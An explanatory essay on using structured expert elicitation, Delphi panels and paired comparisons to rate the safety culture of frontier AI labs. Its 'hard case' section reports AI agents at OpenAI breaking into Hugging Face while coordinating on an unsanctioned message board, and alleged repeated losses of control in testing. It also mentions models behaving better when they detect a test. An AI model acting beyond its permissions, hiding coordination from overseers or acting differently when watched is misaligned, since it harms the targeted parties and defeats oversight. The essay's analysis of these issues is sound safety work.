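# Structured expert elicitation for judging the safety culture of AI labs

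## What is being judged, and why no outcome settles it

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for asking experts set questions, recording how unsure they are and combining their answers by a stated rule. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has the data to calculate, such as how often a new type of dam will fail. Regulators, insurers and would-be employees face a similar problem with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They want to know how seriously these companies treat danger when doing so takes time or money, but few measurements exist to check the many opinions on the subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that when a company finds worrying behaviour in its own system, the risk depends largely on its processes for spotting and handling the problem,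 and that safety audits of whole organisations "are not common".

### From reactors to AI labs

The term safety culture comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, safety culture is the set of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and in the people who work there, that puts the safety of nuclear plants first and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

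RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, finds no universal definition of safety culture in *What is safety culture?* The candidates it lists range from "the way we do things around here" to a shared understanding of the world's hazards. The first is about conduct and the second about belief, so two experts using different definitions could grade the same company differently without disagreeing about the company itself. A workable definition for an AI lab is the shared values, habits and incentives that determine how the organisation treats risk in practice.

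INSAG held that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, and that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. It expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so it drew up pages of pointed questions, many of which apply to an AI lab with little change. One is whether managers use a delay in restarting a reactor over safety concerns to show staff that safety comes first. The same question applies to a delayed model release. For research organisations, INSAG asked whether staff have a way to report findings that undermine an earlier safety analysis, where they can appeal if the first person they tell does nothing, and how often anyone uses these routes. An engineer who discovers that a model behaves better when it detects a test would need such routes.

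In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose adopting the IAEA's inspection method as well. They say its visiting teams watch operations, read documents, interview and survey staff, and review the organisation's past decisions. They suggest that an AI developer might have to earn a high enough score from similar independent assessors. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, already lists signs of a "healthy risk culture", including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action.

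The phrase "the attention warranted by their significance" in the nuclear definition is hard to apply to AI labs because it presupposes some agreement on how significant the issues are. Reactor engineers broadly agree on this, but AI experts do not, so two of them could agree on every fact about how a lab behaves and still disagree on whether its culture is good enough.

### What makes an elicitation structured

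Of every 100 employees at a given lab who privately doubt that a model is safe to release, how many would tell someone with the power to delay the release? This is a target question, meaning that somebody might want the answer badly but nobody can look it up. In a structured elicitation, the analyst fixes the question's wording in advance, chooses experts by stated criteria, and collects each expert's answer separately, along with their uncertainty. An expert might say that the number is most likely near 45, with a 5% chance that it is below 20 and a 5% chance that it is above 80. The analyst also decides how to combine the answers before seeing them, and keeps a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

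An opinion poll measures what a group believes. If a poll finds that 60% of AI researchers distrust a lab, the poll is accurate if 60% of them do, even if the lab is blameless. Elicitation is meant to find the truth about the lab, so its dozen or so experts are chosen for what they know rather than to represent a group. A committee also gathers people for what they know, but its members talk until they reach wording they can all sign. Senior or stubborn members can sway the result, and the final text seldom shows who doubted what. Elicitation is most like a forecasting contest, in which people give probabilities and organisers score them. But contest scores separate good forecasters from bad ones because the organisers choose questions that will have an answer by a known date, and questions about culture rarely do.

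The vocabulary for discussing these answers comes partly from statistics and partly from psychological testing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | The value below which an expert places a given share of the probability | A 95th percentile of 80: the expert sees a 5% chance that more than 80 of the 100 doubters would speak up |
| Credible interval | A range that, in the expert's view, holds the true value with a stated probability | 20 to 80 is the same expert's 90% credible interval |
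| Resolution | The moment at which a question's true answer becomes known | "Will the lab publish a safety report with its next model?" resolves on release day |
| Reliability | How far repeated or parallel ratings of the same thing agree | Two panels read the same file on a lab and both give it 3 out of 5 |
| Validity | How far a rating reflects its intended object | The 3 follows how staff treat risk, and not how well the lab writes about it |
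| Criterion | A measure that analysts trust enough to test other measures against it | An auditor's findings from confidential staff interviews, set beside the panel's 3 |

Reliability is by far the easier of the two qualities to achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for "strong risk culture", citing a mention in its framework document of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Other readers would probably find the same sentence and give a similar mark, even if no engineer at the company had changed how they work.

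### Two meanings of calibration

Forecasters and examiners mean different things by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. When examiners meet to calibrate before marking season, they are trying to make sure that a 3 from one of them means the same as a 3 from another.

Two experts can hold identical beliefs about a lab, down to the number of staff who would speak up, and still rate its culture differently. One gives it 2 out of 5 because she compares it with nuclear plants, while the other compares it with software companies and gives it 4. This difference in severity has no bearing on whether either expert's probabilities deserve trust.

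Improving the match between an expert's probabilities and actual frequencies does little to change how harshly she marks, and vice versa. Practice on quiz questions with feedback may teach a harsh expert to widen her intervals, but she will still mark harshly. Taking a point off a generous rater's marks makes them comparable with a harsher rater's, but it does not show that either rater knows anything about the lab. The two checks also need different data. Testing probabilities against frequencies takes many questions whose answers become known, since one surprise after an 80% forecast proves very little. Comparing harshness only requires raters to mark some of the same labs or invented cases. Nobody needs to know the correct marks, though the comparison will miss a panel that is too lenient as a whole. So when a panel's organisers announce that their raters were calibrated, they may have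 established only that the raters use the scale alike. It is safer to keep the word calibration for the match between probabilities and frequencies, and to call differences in harshness severity.

### Why waiting does not help

Waiting to see what happens to a lab is an unreliable way to learn who judged its safety culture correctly. One reason is that catastrophes may be rare whether the culture is sound or poor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab with a sound culture has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a lab with a poor one has a 3% chance. An observer who starts at even odds between the two and then sees three clean years should raise her probability of a sound culture from 50% to about 51.5%. She would need 108 clean years to reach 90%. If she instead saw a catastrophe in the first year, she should raise her probability of a poor culture to 75%, which leaves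 a 25% chance that the culture was sound and the lab was unlucky.

Real risks may be smaller still. Wasil and colleagues cite the American requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A reactor ten times worse would still have a 96% chance of running for forty years without core damage. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who concluded after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that a danger nobody fully understands may still cause a disaster, however many times it has not done so before.

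Nuclear analysts also use smaller incidents, which are more frequent. INSAG wrote that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term", and pointed to indicators such as unplanned shutdowns and the number and severity of significant events. Researchers have since compared culture surveys with such plant records. Incident records reveal less about safety culture at AI labs. A model that cannot write a working cyberattack will not break into anything, however careless its developer, so a lab can have a clean record simply because its models are less capable than those of other labs.

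Incident counts also depend on who looks for incidents and who reports them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, any count from public sources would have been far too low. Yet a long list can also be a good sign, since INSAG counted it in a plant's favour when staff reported even errors without apparent consequences. The European code should help somewhat, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and asks for any related pattern of near misses. However, those reports go to authorities, and they depend on the developer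 recognising the incident.

There are also only about ten labs. With ten data points, a correlation between culture ratings and incident counts has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant on a standard test. The labs also differ in size, products and legal environment, not just culture.

A lab's safety culture may also have changed by the time an outcome arrives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count safety culture among the "slower-moving elements" of a company, suited to periodic deep assessment, while the behaviour of its software needs continuous monitoring. Culture is slow to change compared with software, but it can change quickly compared with the wait for a catastrophe. A new chief executive or a wave of resignations could change how a lab responds to objections within a year, so an accident in 2030 would be a poor test of a rating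 from 2026.

Even a catastrophe can leave questions about safety culture unresolved, as Chernobyl shows. In 1986 INSAG accepted the Soviet account that operators had repeatedly broken rules. Six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it withdrew much of that account. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The safety rods could also briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core, a flaw discovered at the Ignalina plant in 1983 but never corrected. INSAG shifted its emphasis from the operators to the design, but it still judged the safety culture deficient and extended that judgment to Soviet design and regulation.

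A defender would call that verdict robust, because leaving a known flaw in place is a failure of culture whoever does it. A sceptic would reply that if the verdict stayed the same after so large a change in the facts, it might have stayed the same after almost any change. The sceptic could also point out that INSAG assumed practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants. If they were, other plants had much the same culture without the same disaster, so the explosion doesn't show that Chernobyl's culture differed from theirs.

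### A hard case from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. California sued OpenAI in November. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had tested dangerous technology without enough safeguards. Does the break-in show that OpenAI's safety culture was poor?

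The incident is evidence of a poor safety culture. If such an incident is twice as likely at a lab with a poor culture as at one with a sound culture, an undecided observer should raise her probability that the culture is poor from 50% to 67%. The alleged 80-odd losses of control could raise it further. If many of them came before July and changed nothing in how the company ran its tests, the case would be worryingly similar to Ignalina. We don't know whether that happened, and the figure comes from a lawsuit.

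OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If that is true, the break-in is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals. OpenAI's culture could still be poor, because a whole industry can have a poor safety culture, as INSAG concluded of the Soviet nuclear industry. A panel that wants to use the incident must first decide whether it is ranking labs or holding each to a fixed standard.

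An accident can also happen without anyone being especially careless. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of accident research to argue that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended. It separates losses, the harm itself, from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm. Culture belongs with the hazards, and evidence about it lies mostly in what people did before and after the event. INSAG likewise treated the thoroughness of a plant's reviews after an event and the strength of its corrective action as important indicators of culture.

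Little of that evidence is public for the Hugging Face case. METR's investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, studying the behaviour of the models. A full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, as METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even that would leave out much of what a judge of culture needs to know, such as who inside the company knew of earlier incidents, whether anyone asked to stop the tests, and what happened to anyone who did.

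The break-in alone therefore justifies only a moderate shift towards a poor verdict. It cannot be used to check the ratings experts have given since, because they all knew about it. It could be used to test ratings recorded before July, but one incident at one lab would be a weak test.

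## Questions about a lab's culture that experts can answer

Incidents provide little evidence about a lab's culture, so anyone who wants to judge it today has to ask people who know something about it. Several groups already ask experts to grade labs on safety, though none set out to measure culture alone.

### How experts grade labs now

Six academics and the founder of a youth advocacy group graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, and some from a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. Reviewers read the evidence for the domains nearest their expertise, such as risk assessment or governance, and gave each company a letter grade for each of those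 domains. They decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The indicator closest to culture, which covers whether staff can report concerns safely, is one of four in the governance domain. If reviewers weighted those four equally, it would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade, and a company that went from an F to an A on it would gain 0.17 points overall. That is less than half the gap between the top two companies, Anthropic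 and OpenAI.

The institute's notes on best practice for this indicator include an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The grading sheet lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, so reviewers had to rely on news of dismissals, lawsuits and non-disparagement agreements. They had no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in these cases, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The notes also list a scarcity of leaks as a good sign, because it may mean that the company deals with problems internally, but it may also mean that employees are afraid to leak.

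The scores for risk culture in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are lower still. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic received 50% for requiring periodic training in information security, and xAI received 50% for a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The scores are based on published text, so a company that treats objectors well but publishes nothing about it would score 0%. Conversely, xAI's framework earned 75% for "speak-up culture" because it promised whistleblower protections, yet the Future of Life panel gave xAI an F for governance. According to the frameworks study, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

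An earlier exercise borrowed openly from expert elicitation. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six companies released their policies the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored each company on each practice, giving 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" did and 0 if it did not. Totals ranged from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic.

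| Element of structured elicitation | Future of Life Institute | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | Indicators and grade descriptions, but reviewers choose the weights | Checklists for 65 weighted criteria | 42 practices from a government list |
| Stated choice of experts | Expertise and no conflicts of interest | Staff of SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study | 15 researchers from varied fields |
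| Separate answers | Yes | No, one researcher scores and others review | Yes, with at least two people per score |
| Recorded uncertainty | No | No | Only the "maybe" score |
| Rule for combining answers | Simple averages | Weighted averages | Sum of points |
| Record that others can check | Full evidence, but no individual grades | Score and reasons for all 780 judgments | Open spreadsheet |

The biggest omission in these grades is the reviewers' uncertainty. An F can mean that a reviewer saw strong evidence of bad practice or that she saw no evidence at all. The "maybe" in the 2023 review has a similar flaw, since a company that plainly did half of what the government recommended could get the same single point as one whose policy was too vague to judge.

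The index also hides disagreement among reviewers. A C could be the average of seven Cs or of several As and Fs, and readers can't tell which. This matters because people dispute the panel's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI, and quoted Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. If the institute published each reviewer's grades without names, outsiders could at least see whether one or two harsh reviewers had lowered a company's average.

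### The clarity test

Decision analysts say a question about a lab passes the clarity test if someone who knew every fact about the lab could answer it without asking what it meant. Those facts include what each employee thinks and would do.

The question "Does lab X have a strong safety culture?" is too vague for experts to answer. Even someone who knew everything would have to ask what counts as strong, whether to compare the lab with nuclear plants or with software companies, whose behaviour matters, and what date the question refers to.

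The first step in fixing the question is to choose one aspect of culture. "Can staff at lab X stop an unsafe release?" is narrower, but "stop" could mean delay for a day or cancel, and people will disagree about which releases are unsafe. The answer also differs between a board member and a new engineer. A better question is "What share of lab X's technical staff could delay a release over a safety concern without penalty?" Asking for a share accounts for differences between staff, and referring to an employee's concern means experts don't have to decide whether the model really was unsafe.

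Unfortunately, nobody can observe what people could do until they try, and few will try. A survey answer is observable. So the next version asks what share of technical staff *would say in an anonymous survey* that they could delay a release without penalty. The all-knowing person now has only details to settle, such as who counts as technical and what to do about people who ignore the survey. A final version might read:

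> On 1 March 2027 an outside firm surveys every employee of lab X whose main work is training, testing, securing or deploying models, and all of them reply anonymously. What percentage agree with this statement: "If I had a serious safety concern about a model, I could get its release delayed while someone looked into it, and my career here would not suffer"? "Release" includes giving the model to the lab's own staff.

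The last sentence changes what the question covers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. An employee there might feel able to delay a public launch but have no say over internal use.

Someone who disagrees with the statement could still mean either that she couldn't obtain a delay or that she could but would suffer for it. If the difference matters, the analyst should use two statements.

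These repairs have also changed the question's subject from the lab's culture to what its staff believe, and those beliefs may be wrong if nobody at the lab has ever asked for a delay. A question can also pass the clarity test without being relevant. For example, "How many times does the word 'safety' appear on lab X's home page at noon on 1 March?" is clear but nearly useless for judging the lab's safety culture.

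*Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE stands for structured expert elicitation) includes advice to ask clear, well-defined questions about observable quantities and to use terms that match how experts express their knowledge. For lab culture, these two aims can conflict. A former employee may know a great deal about how managers reacted to bad news but never have thought about it as a percentage. The analyst can let her describe what she saw before asking for numbers.

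Running the survey would be better than asking experts to guess its result. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) warns that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research, and recommends it only where the best available research leaves too much unknown for a timely decision. Outsiders are in that position when labs publish no such surveys. If a lab later publishes one, analysts can check which experts' guesses were close.

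### Percentiles

For a question about an uncertain quantity, like the one above, the analyst asks for a range of values, usually as at least three percentiles. Suppose one expert gives 10%, 35% and 65% as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the share of staff who would agree, and a second expert gives 30%, 60% and 85%.

The analyst can use these six numbers to work out how likely each expert thinks the lab is to pass a 70% benchmark like the Future of Life Institute's. The first expert's 95th percentile is only 65, so the chance is below 5%. Drawing a straight line between the second expert's 50th and 95th percentiles gives about 32%. A simple average of the two is at most about 19%. An insurer could use that figure to decide whether to demand an audit. That would be hard to do with a B from one expert and a D from the other.

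Percentiles also distinguish a middling opinion from ignorance. An expert who has interviewed twenty former employees of one lab might answer 35, 45 and 55. For a lab she knows only from its website, she might answer 5, 45 and 90. Her best guess is 45 for both, so on a letter scale she might well give both a C.

Anyone can give three percentiles for a quantity, even one they know nothing about. Cooke's classical model addresses this problem by scoring experts' percentiles on questions with known answers.

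### Scales with behavioural anchors

A rating scale can cover aspects of culture that are hard to quantify, but only if each point on the scale has a definite meaning. On the Future of Life Institute's scale for governance, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 50% means that a company addressed a criterion moderately, "with decent information". Raters have to decide what "basic", "limited" and "decent" mean.

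A behavioural anchor describes conduct instead. Here is an invented scale for what happened at a lab over the past two years when staff objected to a release on safety grounds:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Managers punished or sidelined at least one person for objecting |
| 2 | Nobody suffered for objecting, but managers gave no reasoned reply |
| 3 | Managers replied with reasons, but no release changed |
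| 4 | At least one release changed or moved because of an objection |
| 5 | As for 4, and someone outside the product teams can order a delay |

Even this scale needs rules. A lab that delayed a release for one objector and dismissed another fits both 1 and 4, so the instructions might say that the lowest matching score applies. A lab where nobody objected doesn't fit any score. Giving it a 3 because that is the middle of the scale would be a mistake, since its staff may have had no reason to object or may have been too scared to.

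Experts can express doubt on such a scale by spreading probability across it, for example 20% on a score of 2, 50% on 3 and 30% on 4. The scores are ordered, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. Moving from 1 to 2 means that managers stop punishing people, which may matter far more than moving from 4 to 5. An analyst who averages scores assumes equal steps, as the Future of Life Institute does when it converts letter grades to numbers. Anchors should reduce differences in harshness between raters but won't remove them, so the analyst still has to estimate how harsh each rater is.

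### Comparing labs in pairs

Many people who can't put a number on a lab's culture can still say which of two labs has the better one. In a paired comparison, each expert sees two labs at a time and picks one. The question still has to pass the clarity test, so "At which lab would a safety objection be more likely to delay a release?" is better than "Which lab is safer?"

The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each lab a positive number, its strength *s*, and assumes that

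P(expert picks A over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose 15 experts compare three labs. Ten pick A over B, ten pick B over C, and twelve pick A over C. The odds for A over B are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, and the odds for B over C are the same. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 4. The model then predicts that 4 out of 5 experts will pick A over C, which matches the 12 out of 15 who did.

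Real answers rarely fit so neatly, so a computer has to find the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. It starts with a guess and repeatedly updates each lab's strength. For A, it divides the number of times experts picked A by the sum of 15/(*s*(A) + *s*(B)) and 15/(*s*(A) + *s*(C)). In the example, this is 22 divided by 2.5 + 3, which gives 4 again, so the calculation has settled.

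If only seven experts had picked A over C, no set of strengths would fit well. The poor fit could be chance, or the experts may have been thinking about different things for different pairs, perhaps secrecy for one and staff departures for another. One expert's answers can also form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone answering by coin toss would produce a circle among three labs a quarter of the time, so one circle proves little. But an expert who produces many circles across nine labs probably has no stable view.

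If A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 2, the odds of an expert like these picking A are 2 to 1. This does not mean that A's culture is twice as good. If A were only slightly better but every expert could see it, all 15 would pick A and the estimated gap would be infinite. A small panel can also produce a lopsided vote by chance. If all 15 experts chose by tossing a coin, at least ten would pick A over B about 15% of the time.

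Paired comparison also measures labs only against each other. Doubling every lab's strength does not change the predictions, and the best of three bad labs still ranks first. An insurer who wants to know whether any lab is good enough needs a fixed reference point, such as a description of a plant or an invented lab, for experts to compare with the real labs.

### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

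Aviation analysts have used paired comparisons for a similar problem. In 2005 the Dutch transport ministry began the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS) to quantify how technical and management changes affect risk at every stage of a flight. Lin (2011), in *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation*, explains why the management part was difficult. Analysts can trace causes close to an accident in time and space, but find it extremely hard to identify hidden management failures systematically. Fatal accidents were also rare, at about 3.6 per ten million scheduled flights in Europe.

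Lin ran two experiments with paired comparisons and listed management actions for dealing with fatigue, weather and workload. Lin, Hale and Van Gulijk (2013) then set out the full approach in *A paired comparison approach to improve the quantification of management influences*. Experts compare management influences in pairs and judge which does more to reduce human or technical failure. A Bayesian belief net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, is then used to turn those judgments into an estimate of risk. The approach treats management functions as specific actions, which helps with the clarity test because experts can judge "change the rota to reduce fatigue" more easily than "manage well".

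Nuclear analysts developed the success likelihood index method in the 1980s to estimate how often operators would make a particular mistake. Experts list the factors that affect performance, assign them weights that add up to 1, and rate the task's conditions on each factor. The index is the sum of each factor's weight times its rating. If time pressure has a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 40 out of 100, training has 0.3 and 60, and written procedures have 0.2 and 60, the index is 20 + 18 + 12 = 50.

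To turn the index into a probability, the analyst needs at least two tasks with known error rates, and assumes that the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line as the index rises. If operators fail one time in 10 at a task with an index of 20, and one time in 10,000 at a task with an index of 80, the line gives about one failure in 300 for an index of 50.

That conversion is the hard part to copy for AI labs. A panel could weight and rate the conditions for raising a concern at each lab, and the resulting index would give a usable ranking. But nobody knows how often serious warnings go unheeded at even two labs, so the analyst can't calibrate the conversion from index to probability. The aviation method has the same limitation, since it relies on a model of how flights go wrong. A probability of disaster derived from culture ratings this way would be mostly made up.

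### Dimensions from the European code

A panel still has to decide which aspects of culture to ask about. The European Union's code of practice is a convenient source because the European Commission limits the code's safety chapter to the few companies with the most advanced models, which are largely the companies a panel would want to rate. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) identifies Measure 8.3 as the one meant to promote a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises some of the measure's examples as the tone set by leaders, incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. The code also lists the anonymous staff surveys mentioned earlier and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy.

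These are headings, and most of them fail the clarity test. The questions below are possible versions that come closer to passing.

| Dimension | Possible question about lab X in 2026 | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | At how many of its all-staff meetings did the chief executive explain a decision to delay or limit a model for safety reasons? | Percentiles |
| Incentives and independence | What percentage of staff who test models for dangerous abilities reported to a manager whose bonus depended on release dates? | Percentiles |
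| Response to reports | What happened when staff objected to a release on safety grounds? | Anchored scale |
| Comfort in raising concerns | What percentage of technical staff would agree that they could get a release delayed without harm to their careers? | Percentiles |
| Whistleblower policy | Did the company publish its policy on its website? | None needed |

The last row needs no experts because anyone can look up the answer. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Leaving such items out of the elicitation saves the panel's time for questions that require judgment.

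For the other rows, it is hard to find people who know the answers. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, which is seldom detailed enough to support meaningful assurance, and they want auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews. The European code may not provide this detail, since it keeps what companies send to the European AI Office confidential. A panel of academics who have never worked at a lab should give very wide intervals for the share of testers whose manager's bonus depends on release dates. If their intervals are narrow, the analyst should ask how they know. Former employees would have a better basis for an answer, although those who left unhappy may not be typical.

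### What gets lost when culture is split into parts

Breaking culture into dimensions makes it easier to ask about, but the dimensions affect one another. Suppose a problem leads to action only if someone notices it, that person tells a manager, and the manager acts. At one lab each step succeeds 80% of the time, so about 51% of problems lead to action. At another lab staff notice and report every problem, but managers act on only 40% of reports, so 40% of problems lead to action. A panel that averages dimension scores would rate the two labs equal, because the average across the three steps is 80% at both.

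Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from judging the whole by a partial unit of analysis. Judgments about culture seem especially prone to them. For example, an anonymous hotline is better evidence of a good safety culture at a lab where managers thank people for bad news than at one where they try to identify the caller. Lin reports a related problem in the aviation work, where the strong emphasis on numbers in CATS restricted what the management part of the model could include.

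Fixed items are also easier to game. Once a lab knows that outsiders count how many staff reports it answers within 30 days, it can send quick, empty answers.

There is still a good case for asking about parts of a lab's culture separately. An overall impression may come mostly from the lab's reputation or one memorable scandal, and it doesn't show the lab what to fix. Specific questions make experts consider evidence they might have skipped. But an overall impression can also influence the answers about each part, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and Mistral has or shares the lowest letter grade in all six. This may be because companies that are careful about one thing are careful about others, or because reviewers who admired a company graded it generously throughout. The averages can't show which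 explanation is right, though a record of each reviewer's grades and reasons would help.

A sensible panel would therefore cover both. Experts could first answer the specific questions, then compare the labs in pairs on culture as a whole. For nine labs, three percentile questions would require 81 numbers from each expert, the anchored scale would add nine ratings, and the pairs would add 36 choices. That is perhaps a day's work for an expert who knows the labs well. If a lab did well on the specific questions but badly in the overall comparison, the analyst would ask the experts what the questions had missed.

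## Delphi panels and what agreement shows

Experts who judge a lab separately will usually give different answers, even to questions that pass the clarity test. An analyst can average those answers at once, or first show the experts what the others said and let them reconsider. The Delphi method is the best-known way to do the second. It is meant to let experts exchange information, as they would in a meeting, while stopping senior or stubborn members from swaying the result.

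### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research institute that did much of its early work for the Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group through repeated questionnaires, with controlled feedback between them. Their experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Nobody has ever learned the right answer, so from the start Delphi was a method for questions that don't get resolved.

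*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. The organisers collect opinions individually and never attach names to them. They feed the results back between rounds in a controlled form, usually as statistics. Finally, they express the group's opinion as a statistical score, whereas a committee would negotiate a text.

Suppose nine experts answer the previous section's survey question about what percentage of lab X's technical staff would say they could safely get a release delayed. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The first answers are 15, 25, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 85. The analyst calculates the median, 45, and the interquartile range, 30 to 60, which holds the middle half of the answers. She sends both to all nine experts, along with the reasons but without names.

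*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range must defend or reconsider them. In the example, these are the experts who answered 15, 25, 70 and 85. In the second round, the panel might answer 30, 35, 38, 42, 45, 48, 50, 55 and 60. The analyst repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers hardly change, and reports the last median as the panel's estimate.

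Delphi panelists answer anonymously, so an expert can abandon a bad estimate without embarrassment, and a junior engineer can make an argument on equal terms with a professor. The drawback is that nobody is accountable for a careless estimate.

### Consensus, stability and accuracy

By the second round, the middle half of the answers covers 12 points instead of 30, but the median hasn't changed. Suppose the lab then runs the survey and 72% of staff agree with the statement. The panel's median was 27 points too low in both rounds. The expert who first said 70 was nearly right, but she lowered her answer to 55 in response to the feedback.

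This panel reached consensus, meaning that its answers ended up close together, but they didn't become more accurate. Stability, by contrast, means that answers hardly change from one round to the next. Twenty experts who split evenly between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and stay there after reading each other's reasons, are stable without consensus. This result is useful because it suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from a misunderstanding. Another round would probably just tire some of them into agreeing.

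Analysts can observe consensus and stability in any panel, but they can check accuracy only once the answer is known. Consensus may be a poor substitute for that check. Dalkey reported that answers converged markedly in most of RAND's experiments, starting with a wide spread that shrank in each later round. If panels converge on most questions, convergence on a lab's score is weak evidence about the lab.

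Organisers also decide how much agreement counts as consensus. Suppose 20 experts score a lab from 1 to 5, and two give it a 2, eleven a 3, six a 4 and one a 5. These scores meet a rule that 80% must be within one point of the median, since 95% are, and a rule that the interquartile range must be no wider than one point. They fail a rule that 70% of experts must choose the same score, because only 55% chose 3. No theory shows which rule is right, so the organisers should fix theirs before the first round, when they can't yet see which one would give them the result they want.

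What agreement shows also depends on the scale. On the previous section's scale for objections, a 2 meant that managers gave objectors no reasoned reply, and a 4 meant that objections had changed at least one release. Experts who are all "within one point of 3" could therefore disagree about whether objections at the lab have ever had an effect.

Dropouts can produce consensus too. If 24 out of 30 experts give a lab a low score, 80% agree. If four of the six dissenters then tire of defending their scores and leave, 24 out of 26 agree, or 92%, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the experts who stayed.

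### When feedback helps

Whether feedback improves a panel's estimate depends on which experts revise theirs. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 70. Two of them know the lab well and say 68 and 72, while the other three are mostly guessing and say 20, 30 and 40. The average is 46. If all five move halfway towards that average, the spread halves but the average is still 46. If only the three guessers move halfway, the average rises to about 51. If only the two informed experts do, it falls to about 41.

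Feedback helps when better-informed members move less than the others. People who know the facts should be harder to sway, but confidence and knowledge don't always go together, and an informed expert who sees that she is far from everyone else may conclude that she has missed something. A median alone makes this more likely because it shows her where the majority is but not why. If the feedback includes reasons, she can at least see that three of the others are relying on the lab's website.

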